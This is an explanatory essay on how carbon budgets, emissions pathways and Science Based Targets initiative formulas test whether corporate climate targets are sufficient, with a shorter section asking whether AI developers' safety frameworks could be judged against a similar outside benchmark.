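# Carbon budgets as a test of whether corporate climate targets are sufficient, and whether AI safety commitments could have an equivalent

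## What is the difference between meeting a target and setting a sufficient one?

A corporate climate target is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount by a stated year. Climate policy has an external standard for judging such promises. Scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can emit before warming passes a chosen limit, modellers work out year-by-year emissions pathways that stay within that amount, and a standard-setting body uses the pathways to set a minimum cut for each company. The developers of the most capable AI systems also make public promises about how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Whether a similar standard could exist for those promises is an open question. Answering it starts with distinguishing whether a developer keeps its promise from whether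 it promised enough.

A hypothetical manufacturer emitted 100,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2025 and promised to cut that by 10% by 2030. In 2030 it emits 90,000 tonnes. An auditor checks the fuel bills and meter readings, confirms the figure, and correctly reports that the company met its target.

The world needed larger cuts than the manufacturer's 10%. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares their pledges with that goal every year, and in October 2026 it concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP* (2026) that the best remaining route lets warming peak at around 1.7–1.8°C before it comes back down. That route requires global emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, measured from 2025. If the manufacturer had cut its emissions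 at that rate, it would have emitted 82,000 tonnes in 2030. It emitted 8,000 more, and the audit could not have revealed this because the auditor checked only whether the manufacturer had met its 10% target, which it had.

Attainment is whether a company met its target. Adequacy is whether meeting the target would be enough for the goal behind it. The auditor compared the promised cut with the actual cut and took the promised cut as given. Judging adequacy requires a third number from outside the company, and the standard that supplies it is an adequacy benchmark. A more rigorous audit with better meters would make everyone surer that 90,000 is right, but it wouldn't show whether a 10% cut is enough.

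Audits of this kind can rank a company that emits less below one that emits more. Suppose a competitor of the same size promised a 25% cut and achieved 20%. It emits 80,000 tonnes in 2030, which is less than the manufacturer emits and less than 82,000, but it fails its audit because it missed its own target. A chief executive who wants a clean record would promise less next time.

Governments are in the same position as the manufacturer. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's executive summary, the newest national pledges would cut world emissions by 5–8% by 2030 if countries carried them out in full, but the best remaining route requires a cut of 18%. By 2035 the gap reaches 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, compared with world emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. (CO2 equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount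 of CO2 with the same warming effect.) UNEP assumes that countries meet their pledges, so the whole gap exists because the pledges are too small.

Whether a target is inadequate depends on the goal and the starting year, though. UNEP also models a looser scenario, with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, which requires a cut of only 11% by 2030 (with a range of 0 to 23%). The manufacturer's 10% nearly meets that. The starting year matters as much. UNEP's previous benchmark, for a world that overshot 1.5°C by no more than 0.1°C, was 43% below 2019 levels by 2030, and a 10% cut from 2019 would have been less than a quarter of it. Delay has also made the required cuts steeper. The old benchmark implied cuts averaging 5.0% a year, while the new one implies 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, for a worse temperature outcome. A company's target can therefore become inadequate after it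 is set because everyone else cut emissions too slowly.

Another problem with the 82,000 tonnes is that 18% is an average for the whole world. A cement maker might reasonably cut less if power companies cut more, because making cement gives off CO2 whatever fuel the company burns. So the comparison was only rough, and to do it properly, someone has to decide how to share out the cuts.

Meeting a target is still not trivial. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020 and found that 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared, which leaves 633. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the market did not react significantly to them. Even if all 633 remaining firms met their targets, that count would not show how many of the targets were a small fraction of what the climate goal required.

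NewClimate, a climate research organisation, argues that the present system rewards ambition over action, because companies win recognition for announcing impressive targets and face weak scrutiny over whether they meet them. Even a perfect test of whether targets are sufficient would not fix this, because it would not check whether companies deliver.

### Whose emissions, and who checks the target

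Measuring how far a company's emissions fell requires first deciding which emissions are the company's. The accounting rules come from the GHG Protocol, a standards body, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers the electricity, heat, steam and cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. For an industrial bakery, the gas burned in the ovens is scope 1, the power station that supplies its electricity is scope 2, and the wheat farms and hired lorries are scope 3. According to GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026), the main corporate standard first appeared in 2001 and the separate scope 3 standard in 2011.

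Whether a target means much can depend on which scopes it covers. Suppose the manufacturer's 100,000 tonnes were its scope 1 and 2 emissions, and its suppliers and customers accounted for another 400,000. Its 10% cut then removes 10,000 tonnes out of 500,000, or 2%. The promise and the audit were both accurate, but they left out most of the emissions connected with the business.

Corporate targets usually aim for net zero. Globally, net zero means that people remove as much CO2 from the atmosphere as they emit, which happens around 2050 on UNEP's best remaining route, at about the time temperatures peak. To reach net zero as SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) defines it, a company has to cut its emissions in all three scopes to zero or a small residual level, then neutralise what is left by removing CO2 from the air and storing it durably. Residual emissions are those that remain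 after the company has used every measure the pathways allow for, in many cases roughly a tenth of the starting amount. Buying credits to cover unchanged emissions doesn't qualify. At two percentage points a year, the manufacturer would need 45 years to cut its emissions by 90%, reaching that level in 2070.

Companies set their own climate targets. The most widely used standard for judging them comes from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity developed with support from organisations including the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF. More than 11,000 companies have targets that passed its process. The law firm Slaughter and May says companies, investors and civil society generally treat the standard as the benchmark for a "credible" net-zero commitment. The SBTi writes the rules, and a validator, a body that checks targets against an outside standard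 before companies carry them out, decides whether each target conforms. An SBTi subsidiary hosts the validation service.

The manufacturer's 10% target would be too small to pass under Version 1.3.1 of the SBTi's standard. Companies can keep submitting targets under that version until 31 January 2028, although the SBTi published Version 2.0 in June 2026 and it takes effect in February 2027, according to *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026). *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 Method Appendix* (SBTi, 2026) requires companies to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by at least 4.2% of the base-year amount for every year of the target. Over the five years from 2025 to 2030, that makes 21%, or 79,000 tonnes for the manufacturer. If half its emissions came from purchased electricity, the requirement would rise to about 26%. A company that started from 2020 would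 have to cut at least 42% by 2030.

The manufacturer fails on any of these counts before it has cut any emissions, however reliably it goes on to meet its target. The 21% and 18% figures differ because UNEP was describing the whole world's emissions on one route, while the SBTi applies its own formula with its own floor. Two careful bodies can therefore both start from climate science and give the same company different numbers.

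Passing would also have had limits, because SBTi cautions in a footnote to Version 2.0 that alignment with a net-zero pathway does not guarantee that one company's target will be enough on its own to get a sector or an economy to net zero. A single company's target is therefore adequate if it covers the company's share, but whether the world reaches the goal depends on what everyone else does.

### What an adequacy benchmark needs

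The manufacturer's case shows what has to be in place before an outsider can call a target too weak. There are four requirements.

1. A limit chosen outside the company. Without one, a company can only measure itself against its own past, and any cut looks like progress. Governments supplied the limit when they agreed on a ceiling for warming in Paris, and scientists translate it into a quantity of CO2 that the world can still emit.

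2. A common unit. If one company reports cleaner deliveries and another reports a new boiler, nobody can add the two up or set them against a world total. Climate policy uses the tonne of CO2 equivalent, which companies count under shared accounting rules.

3. An allocation rule, meaning a formula that divides the total among companies. The manufacturer could accept UNEP's 18% without argument and still maintain that other firms should do the cutting. The SBTi's methods close off that reply by converting a global or sector pathway into a minimum target for each company.

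4. A way for an outsider to check the result. A benchmark that only the company can apply gives it the last word on its own promise. The SBTi publishes its standard and equations, so a validator, or anyone else who has the company's base-year figures, can repeat the calculation.

The requirements depend on one another. An allocation rule needs a limit to divide, and an auditor cannot use that limit until someone expresses it in a unit that companies can measure. Climate policy did not get all four requirements at once, and some are still changing. In July 2026, for example, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it and the International Organization for Standardization would merge their corporate carbon accounting standards into one. The unit is probably the most settled of the four, because a tonne stays the same even when people disagree about how many a company may emit.

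### The same question for AI developers

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a climate target is its frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Some developers call theirs a "preparedness framework" or a "responsible scaling policy". At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Much of what the frameworks contain is voluntary.

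Research has already checked whether AI companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The scores are based on public disclosures, so a company may have scored zero because it disclosed nothing relevant, even if it kept its promise. But even a score of 100% would show only that a company did what it had committed to do, not that the commitments were sufficient.

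Frontier safety frameworks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model's score exceeds a set threshold. The developer tests a model, finds that it exceeds the threshold, adds the safeguards and releases it, and an auditor confirms each step. If the threshold was too high, or the safeguards stop only some of the people who would misuse the model, the framework permitted too much risk even though the developer fully complied with it.

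As with the manufacturer, "too much" has to be judged against something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says a framework should state the maximum risk that the developer will accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically lack quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation or nuclear power, and outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited. Even if developers published such a figure, each would choose its own, much as the manufacturer chose 10%.

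For the manufacturer, an outsider could propose 82,000 tonnes or 79,000 and argue about which is right. For the developer, the missing number would be a level of risk. Someone other than the developer would have to choose that level, find a unit to express it in, and work out how much of it one developer among a dozen may use up and how anyone outside the company could tell how much it had used.

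## How do scientists work out how much carbon can still be emitted?

Climate policy can set a global total because the warming from CO2 is almost proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. It hardly matters whether a tonne was emitted in 1960 or 2020. One reason is that much of the CO2 that land and ocean don't absorb stays in the air for centuries. They have absorbed 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before it, but the ocean also becomes less able to absorb carbon and heat, and the two effects nearly cancel out. By contrast, most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, so its warming depends mainly on how much people emit each year, and a cumulative total would be of little use.

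Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of CO2. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated limit. People have to choose both the limit and the chance, because science can't determine them. Governments chose 1.5°C, and the usual choice for the chance is 50%.

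### The budget equation

The standard method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update its inputs every year. In words, the equation is:

*Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future non-CO2 warming − warming after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2 − Earth-system feedbacks*

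| Term | Value for 1.5°C | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.5°C | Choice |
| Warming so far (2016–2025 average) | 1.24°C | Measurement, plus modelling to separate human from natural causes |
| Future non-CO2 warming | 0.10°C | Modelling, with assumed cuts in other pollutants |
| Warming after emissions stop | No deduction | Modelling |
| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 | 0.45°C | Measurement and modelling; the chosen chance decides which estimate to use |
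| Earth-system feedbacks | 7 billion tonnes | Modelling |

To calculate warming so far, scientists count only the warming that humans have caused since 1850–1900. If they used the measured temperature, natural swings such as El Niño would shrink the budget in hot years and enlarge it in cool ones. Averaging over ten years makes the figure steadier, but the average represents warming at the middle of the decade. Forster and colleagues therefore also subtract from the budget the 213 billion tonnes that people emitted in the five years after that midpoint.

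Future non-CO2 warming covers the effects of methane, nitrous oxide and other gases, and of aerosols, which are fine particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming. Many aerosols come from burning coal and oil, so their cooling effect fades as countries close coal plants. Warming after emissions stop is how much temperatures might still change once the world reaches net zero CO2. Earth-system feedbacks are extra releases not counted in the other terms, such as carbon from thawing permafrost.

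With the 2026 inputs, 1.5 minus 1.24 minus 0.10 leaves 0.16°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of the decade. Subtracting the 213 billion emitted since then and the 7 billion for feedbacks leaves roughly 140 billion. The published figure is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and the difference comes from rounding in the inputs. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, so the budget would last a little more than three years at that rate.

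Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030, close to when the carbon budget would run out at current emissions, in early 2029. Forster and colleagues don't expect the two dates to match exactly, because other pollutants continue to warm and cool the planet and past CO2 emissions may still cause some further warming.

### How much the number can move

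The 1.5°C budget is a small difference between large numbers, so modest changes in the inputs change it a lot. Each hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 billion tonnes, or about six months of emissions. The uncertainty range for warming so far is 1.0 to 1.5°C. If warming is 1.0°C, the same calculation gives a budget of about 670 billion tonnes, but if it is 1.5°C, the world has already used up the budget.

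The chosen chance matters because nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes. The 0.45°C figure is a median, so the true value is as likely to be higher as lower. Anyone who wants better than even odds has to plan for a higher value. Suppose CO2 warms the planet by a fifth more, 0.54°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The 0.16°C then allows 296 billion tonnes instead of 356 billion, and after the same deductions 76 billion remain, which is 44% less than before. Published figures show an effect of about this size. *International in 2026*, a magazine article, gives 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025 for a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C, and 80 billion for a 67% chance.

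Raising the temperature limit has a much larger effect. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group that publishes its own annual estimate, put the budget from January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The 2°C budget is about six times as large as the 1.5°C budget. The project's 1.5°C estimate is 40 billion tonnes higher than Forster and colleagues' estimate for the same starting date, a difference of nearly a year's emissions.

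The group's November 2026 update, as CSIRO reports it, lowers the three figures to 150, 510 and 1,035 billion tonnes. It projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because of an oil shock. But emissions from deforestation and other land use are rising, so total CO2 emissions go up from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate the budgets would last less than four years, 12 years and 24 years. The 1.5°C budget fell by 20 billion tonnes between the two editions, less than half of a year's emissions, so revisions to the estimate must have offset the rest.

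Other revisions have shrunk the budget, and by larger amounts. The IPCC's budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues find that it has since fallen by 370 billion tonnes. Emissions used up about 250 billion tonnes, and updated science removed the other 120 billion, nearly a quarter of the original budget. Most of that revision comes from improved estimates of how much cooling the world will lose as aerosols decline, with smaller amounts from higher recent warming and a newer set of scenarios.

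The carbon budget also depends on emissions of other pollutants, such as methane from cattle and leaking gas pipes. It assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Depending on how well those cuts go, the budget could rise or fall by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole 1.5°C budget.

The quoted odds cover only the uncertainty in how strongly the planet warms in immediate response to CO2. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainties about other pollutants, feedbacks and warming after emissions stop, the budget for a high chance of meeting a low limit becomes negative. The 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C is therefore better read as "almost nothing" than as a precise allowance. The 2°C budget is more reliable, since an error of 200 billion tonnes would change it by about a fifth.

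### Passing 1.5°C and coming back

Even when the remaining budget is above zero, the world may not be able to stay within it. If CO2 emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year, they would have to reach zero in about six years, by early 2032, to keep the total to 130 billion tonnes. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reported that UNEP concluded in September 2026 that the strictest pathways available around the time of the Paris Agreement "are no longer feasible".

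The 1.5°C limit applies to an average over several decades, so a single hot year does not show whether the world has passed it. Shorter averages will probably pass 1.5°C first. The Climate Centre reports that the World Meteorological Organization sees a 75% chance that the average for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C.

Overshoot means passing a temperature limit and later returning below it. UNEP's best remaining route has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C or below by 2100, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair. UNEP also had to decide what counted as possible. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who works on carbon budgets, explains that the route stays within "defined feasibility and sustainability guardrails" (Rogelj, 2026).

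The proportionality used to calculate the budget can also be used to estimate how much CO2 would have to be removed from the air to bring the temperature back down. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C means removing about 220 billion tonnes, or roughly five years of current emissions. Going from 1.7°C to 1.5°C would mean removing more than ten years' worth, although cuts in methane could provide some of the cooling. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne of CO2 lowers the temperature by as much as emitting a tonne raises it. Forster and colleagues consider that reasonable for a small overshoot, but in some models it holds less well for a large one.

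The longer emissions cuts are delayed, the more warming carbon removal would later have to reverse. Every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming, according to Rogelj in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report*. The carbon budget gives a similar figure, since five years of emissions at 42 billion tonnes a year add up to 210 billion tonnes, which causes about 0.09°C of warming from CO2 alone.

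### From a total to a pathway

A carbon budget limits total emissions but doesn't set their timing. The world could cut emissions quickly now and slowly later, or delay the cuts and then remove CO2 from the air. To set a target for 2030, someone has to choose a pathway for emissions over time.

Most pathways come from integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Modellers feed in assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of technologies, set a climate goal, and calculate an emissions pathway that would meet it. Many models calculate the cheapest pathway. The result is a scenario of what would have to happen under those assumptions, not a forecast.

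The IPCC sorts the 1,202 scenarios in its latest assessment's database into eight categories by how much warming they lead to. The strictest, C1, contains 97. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Cross-Sector Pathway Documentation* (2025) defines C1 scenarios as those with at least a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot. They can still have up to a 67% chance of passing 1.5°C at some point this century, by a median of about 0.12°C. UNEP now says these scenarios are no longer achievable.

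The number of scenarios in a category does not show how likely that outcome is, because research teams built the scenarios to answer their own questions and some teams contributed many more than others. The SBTi therefore had to decide which of the 97 to use. Under the six principles in its March 2025 draft, a pathway should be ambitious, responsible, rigorous, actionable, robust and transparent. A scenario counted as ambitious if it was in C1, rigorous if it had passed the IPCC's vetting, and transparent if its data were public. The SBTi turned the other three principles into numerical limits.

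| Principle | Limit on each scenario | C1 scenarios that meet it (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Less than 100 exajoules of energy a year from crops, wood and other plant material | 30 |
| Responsible | Less than 3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year removed by burning plant material and burying the CO2 | 35 |
| Responsible | Less than 3.6 billion tonnes of CO2 removed by new forests in 2050 | 80 |
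| Actionable | Less than 214 billion tonnes of CO2 stored underground by 2050 | 83 |
| Actionable | No more novel CO2 removal in 2020 than the 2.3 million tonnes a year achieved in reality | 92 |
| Robust | No more help from land use by 2050 than the SBTi's separate land-sector pathway provides | 95 |

Only 19 scenarios passed all six tests, according to the draft's main text (one table caption gives 16). The limit on plant-based energy rules out the most, 67 by itself. Research can estimate how much land energy crops would need and how that would affect food supplies and wildlife. How much of that harm to accept in exchange for slower cuts in fossil fuels is a value judgement, and a different judgement would have let in different scenarios.

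The SBTi added a twentieth scenario, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The scenarios were published between 2018 and 2021, and many assumed steep cuts from 2020 that did not happen. On average, their figure for fossil CO2 emissions in 2023 was 7.3 billion tonnes below the actual 37 billion. To correct for this, the SBTi raised each scenario's starting point to the actual figure but kept its total emissions to 2050 the same, which makes the later cuts steeper. It then took the median of the 20 scenarios at each time step and added the other greenhouse gases.

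The result was a single cross-sector pathway, which most companies with SBTi-approved targets would use. In it, emissions from energy and industry, measured in CO2 equivalent, fall 45% from 2020 levels by 2030 and 89% by 2050. The middle half of the scenarios have cuts of 35% to 48% by 2030. The previous version of the pathway required cuts of 42% by 2030 and 90% by 2050, so the new database and filters changed the required cuts by only a few percentage points.

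The pathway depends on building clean energy very quickly, with renewables supplying 40% of the world's primary energy in 2030 and 65% in 2050. Excluding plant-based fuels, which the filters restrict, the IEA expects renewables to reach only 9% and 18% under current policies. However, models can overestimate or underestimate this growth. According to UNEP's summary on Desdemona Despair, solar and wind power have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement.

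The pathway also assumes 8 to 34 billion tonnes of CO2 removal by 2050 through novel methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, rather than through planting trees. Even the low end averages more than 250 million tonnes a year over three decades, over a hundred times the SBTi's figure of 2.3 million tonnes for the current rate. The assumed total is modest compared with most C1 scenarios.

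According to SBTi, the pathway stays within the carbon budget for at least a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It allows about 450 billion tonnes of CO2 from energy and industry between 2020 and 2050, which fits within the IPCC's original budget of 500 billion. The newer estimate implies a budget of only 380 billion tonnes, counting the 250 billion emitted since 2020 and the 130 billion left at the start of 2026. Even with 34 billion tonnes of novel CO2 removal, the pathway would exceed that budget by 36 billion unless forests and soils absorbed the difference, and land use currently adds CO2 to the air.

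In June 2026, SBTi (2026) published newer values in a draft for public comment. The draft also excludes scenarios in which fossil fuel use does not keep declining after 2050, which leaves only eight, seven from the IPCC database and one from the IEA. Four of the seven come from versions of one model, REMIND, so the median is far from a summary of independent estimates. The 2025 draft lists one of those four as rejected for having too much novel carbon removal in 2020, although both drafts state the same limit.

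The cuts are now smaller. In the draft, global emissions from energy and industry fall from 42.5 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2020 to 24.9 billion in 2030 and 7.2 billion in 2050, reductions of 41% and 83%. Advanced economies cut their emissions by 53% by 2030 and 89% by 2050, while emerging and developing economies cut theirs by 37% and 81%. The SBTi converts such figures into a company's own target in a separate step.

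The new values already understate real emissions. They put 2025 emissions from energy and industry at 33.2 billion tonnes, counting all greenhouse gases. Forster and colleagues report an initial projection of 38.9 billion tonnes for that year from fossil and industrial CO2 alone. To get from that level to the draft's 2030 figure, the world would have to cut this CO2 by at least 36% in five years. UNEP's best remaining route, which covers emissions from every source, requires an 18% cut.

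## How is the global limit turned into a target for one company?

The SBTi uses formulas to turn a pathway into a target for one company. The company enters a few figures about itself, and the formula gives the most it may emit in its target year. The newest formulas are in SBTi's draft *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), which also contains the newer pathway values and was open for comment until August. According to SBTi's *Corporate Net Zero Standard Version 2 Launch Webinar Slides*, a final version will follow the comment period, but none appears to have replaced the draft by early December 2026.

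The draft offers three methods for scope 1, a company's direct emissions.

| Method | What the target limits | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear contraction | Tonnes emitted in the target year | Services, general operations and manufacturing |
| Sectoral Decarbonization Approach | Emissions per unit of output in the target year | Steel, cement, chemicals, buildings, shipping and aviation |
| Asset decarbonization plan | Tonnes emitted in the target year, based on a schedule for closing or converting equipment | Any company |

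### Linear contraction

The simplest method draws a straight line from a company's recent emissions down to zero, or to the residual emissions in its industry's pathway.

*Annual cut = (base-year emissions − residual emissions) ÷ (net-zero year − base year)*

*Target = base-year emissions − annual cut × number of years to the target year*

The base year is the most recent year for which the company has a complete emissions count. The net-zero year is 2050, unless the company or its industry's pathway has an earlier one. If all of the manufacturer's 100,000 tonnes in 2025 came from its own boilers and vehicles, it would have 25 years to reach zero, so it would need to cut 4,000 tonnes a year. Its 2030 target would be 80,000 tonnes, close to the 79,000 under the older version of the standard.

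The draft's example is a company with two activities. Its cement production emits 80 tonnes and may still emit 5 in 2050, so it has to cut 3 tonnes a year. Its machinery production emits 20 tonnes and has to reach zero by 2040, which requires a cut of 1.33 tonnes a year. After five years, cement emits 65 tonnes and machinery 13.3, for a total of 78.3 tonnes, a cut of 21.7%. The draft gives 73.4 tonnes and 26.6%, mainly because it calculates 80 minus 15 as 60 instead of 65.

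Most of the work on pathways does not affect this calculation. For general scope 1 emissions, the method uses no pathway and assumes that they reach zero by the net-zero year. The cross-sector pathway, with its heavily filtered scenarios, applies mainly to scope 3. If the SBTi changed its filters, the manufacturer's 80,000 tonnes would stay the same unless the net-zero date also changed. Purchased electricity has its own pathway, which falls almost to zero by 2040 in advanced economies and by 2045 elsewhere. A company in an advanced economy that starts from 2025 would have to cut its emissions from purchased electricity by about a third by 2030.

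The SBTi also measures progress in the target year alone, so the manufacturer can meet its target whether it cuts emissions steadily or waits until the final year. It emits 440,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2030 if it follows the straight line, and 480,000 if it changes nothing until 2030 and then drops to 80,000 that year.

### Two firms, one of which starts late

Linear contraction ignores what a company emitted before its base year. Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes in 2020. The first starts cutting its emissions in a straight line to reach zero by 2050. The second keeps emitting 100 tonnes a year until 2030, when it sets its first target, and then also cuts in a straight line to zero by 2050. If the first firm renews its target in 2030, the formula requires the same percentage cut from both.

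| | Early starter | Late starter |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2030 | 67 t | 100 t |
| Required cut, 2030–2035 | 25% | 25% |
| Target for 2035 | 50 t | 75 t |
| Total emitted, 2020–2030 | 833 t | 1,000 t |
| Total emitted, 2030–2050 | 667 t | 1,000 t |
| Total emitted, 2020–2050 | 1,500 t | 2,000 t |

Both paths fit the formula, but the late starter emits a third more. It also gets a larger allowance after 2030 because it had not cut its emissions. Sharing out future emissions in proportion to recent ones is usually called grandfathering. Warming depends on total emissions, so two companies with equally valid targets can contribute to it by amounts that differ by 500 tonnes.

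SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2025), the previous draft of the methods, states that linear contraction is not designed to keep a company within the pathway's carbon budget or to correct for earlier overshoot.

SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Target-Setting Methods Documentation* (2025) included an alternative called budget-conserving contraction, which gave each company an emissions total counted from the pathway's starting year and subtracted what the company had emitted since. With a 2020 start, the late starter would have a total of 1,500 tonnes and would have used 1,000 of them by 2030. To stay within the remaining 500 while cutting in a straight line from 100 tonnes a year, it would have to halve its emissions by 2035 and reach zero by 2040.

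The SBTi dropped this method after a public consultation. According to its *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), 47% of respondents preferred linear contraction and 31% preferred the budget-conserving version. Many found the budget-conserving version too complex, and it needed historical data that some companies could not obtain. Industry supplied three-quarters of the 857 survey responses, so the preference for the easier method is not surprising.

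The SBTi's better argument came from its internal analysis, which found that the two methods give much more similar targets if companies have to use a recent base year. This is roughly right for a company that starts now, but less so with each year of delay. If a firm whose emissions have been flat since 2020 starts from 2025, it has to cut them by 20% in five years under linear contraction and by 25% under the budget-conserving method. If it starts from 2030, the figures are 25% and 50%.

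### The Sectoral Decarbonization Approach

A limit in tonnes works badly for a company whose output changes a lot. A cement maker that takes over a closed rival's customers could miss its target even if it made every tonne of cement more cleanly than before. The Sectoral Decarbonization Approach (SDA) therefore limits emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement. The SBTi credits the SDA's equations to Krabbe and colleagues' *Aligning corporate greenhouse-gas emissions targets with climate goals* (2015).

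The method first divides the global total among industries. SBTi's *Sectoral Decarbonization Approach (SDA)* (2015) took this division from an International Energy Agency scenario for 2°C, which was based on the lowest-cost mix of technologies across the economy. Electricity generation had to cut its CO2 per unit of output most steeply, while cement, aluminium and aviation had smaller cuts. The scenario also included forecasts of output growth between 2010 and 2050, ranging from 26% for cement to 169% for aluminium. An industry's pathway therefore sets out both how much it will produce each year and how much CO2 it may emit per unit.

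Companies begin at different intensities, and the formula brings them all to the same one by the net-zero year:

*CI(y) = d · p(y) · m(y) + SI(net-zero year)*

CI(y) is the company's target intensity in year y, and SI is the industry's intensity on the pathway. The draft's example is a cement maker that produced 10,000 tonnes of cement in 2025 and emitted 7,000 tonnes of CO2, an intensity of 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement.

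| Symbol | Meaning | Calculation | Cement example for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Initial gap between the company and the industry's end point | Company's base-year intensity − SI(net-zero year) | 0.7 − 0.033 = 0.667 |
| p(y) | Sector decarbonization index, the share of the industry's own fall in intensity that is still to come | [SI(y) − SI(net-zero year)] ÷ [SI(base year) − SI(net-zero year)] | 0.813 |
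| m(y) | Market share parameter | Company's base-year market share ÷ its share in year y, with a maximum of 1 | 1.00 |
| SI(net-zero year) | The industry's end point | From the pathway | 0.033 |

The market share parameter is 1 because the company expects to grow by about half a percent, the same rate as its industry. The company's target is 0.667 × 0.813 × 1.00 + 0.033 = 0.575 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, a cut of 18%.

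The draft's results, 0.613 and a cut of 12.5%, do not follow from its inputs. A result of 0.613 would require a decarbonization index of 0.87. But the draft says the index falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 25 years, which would put it at 0.8 after five, so the index of 0.813 is probably right and the final answer wrong. At the company's forecast output, the difference is about 380 tonnes of CO2 in 2030. A company that relied on the published answer would make a cut about 30% too small.

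The market share parameter tightens the target for companies that grow faster than their industry. If the cement maker expected to sell 12,000 tonnes in 2030, m would fall to 0.84 and the company's target to 0.487, a cut of 30%. It would sell almost 2,000 more tonnes of cement, but its total allowed emissions would rise by only 65 tonnes of CO2, from 5,779 to 5,844.

Differences in starting intensity matter much less in the early years. A cleaner cement works that began at 0.5 would get a 2030 target of 0.413, a cut of 17.5%, compared with 17.8% for the one that began at 0.7. The end point of 0.033 is so close to zero that both works have to eliminate nearly all their emissions. The SDA therefore gives them almost the same percentage cut, as a grandfathering rule would.

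### Why the sector's targets add up

The SDA can reproduce the industry's total exactly, unlike linear contraction with its moving base years. In the four-step proof, CA is the company's output and SA is the industry's.

1. A company's target emissions are its output times its target intensity: *CA(y) · d · p(y) · m(y) + CA(y) · SI(net-zero year)*.

2. Without the maximum of 1, m(y) equals *[CA(base) ÷ SA(base)] × [SA(y) ÷ CA(y)]*. The company's future output, CA(y), cancels out of the first term and leaves *CA(base) · d · p(y) · SA(y) ÷ SA(base)*. This part of the allowance stays the same however much the company grows.

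3. *CA(base) · d* is the company's base-year emissions minus what it would have emitted at the industry's end point. Across every company in the industry, these amounts add up to *SA(base) · [SI(base) − SI(net-zero year)]*. Multiplying by *p(y) · SA(y) ÷ SA(base)* turns that into *SA(y) · [SI(y) − SI(net-zero year)]*.

4. If the companies' forecasts add up to the industry's forecast, the second terms add up to *SA(y) · SI(net-zero year)*. Adding the two sums gives *SA(y) · SI(y)*, which is the industry's output times its intensity on the pathway, or exactly the emissions that the pathway allows.

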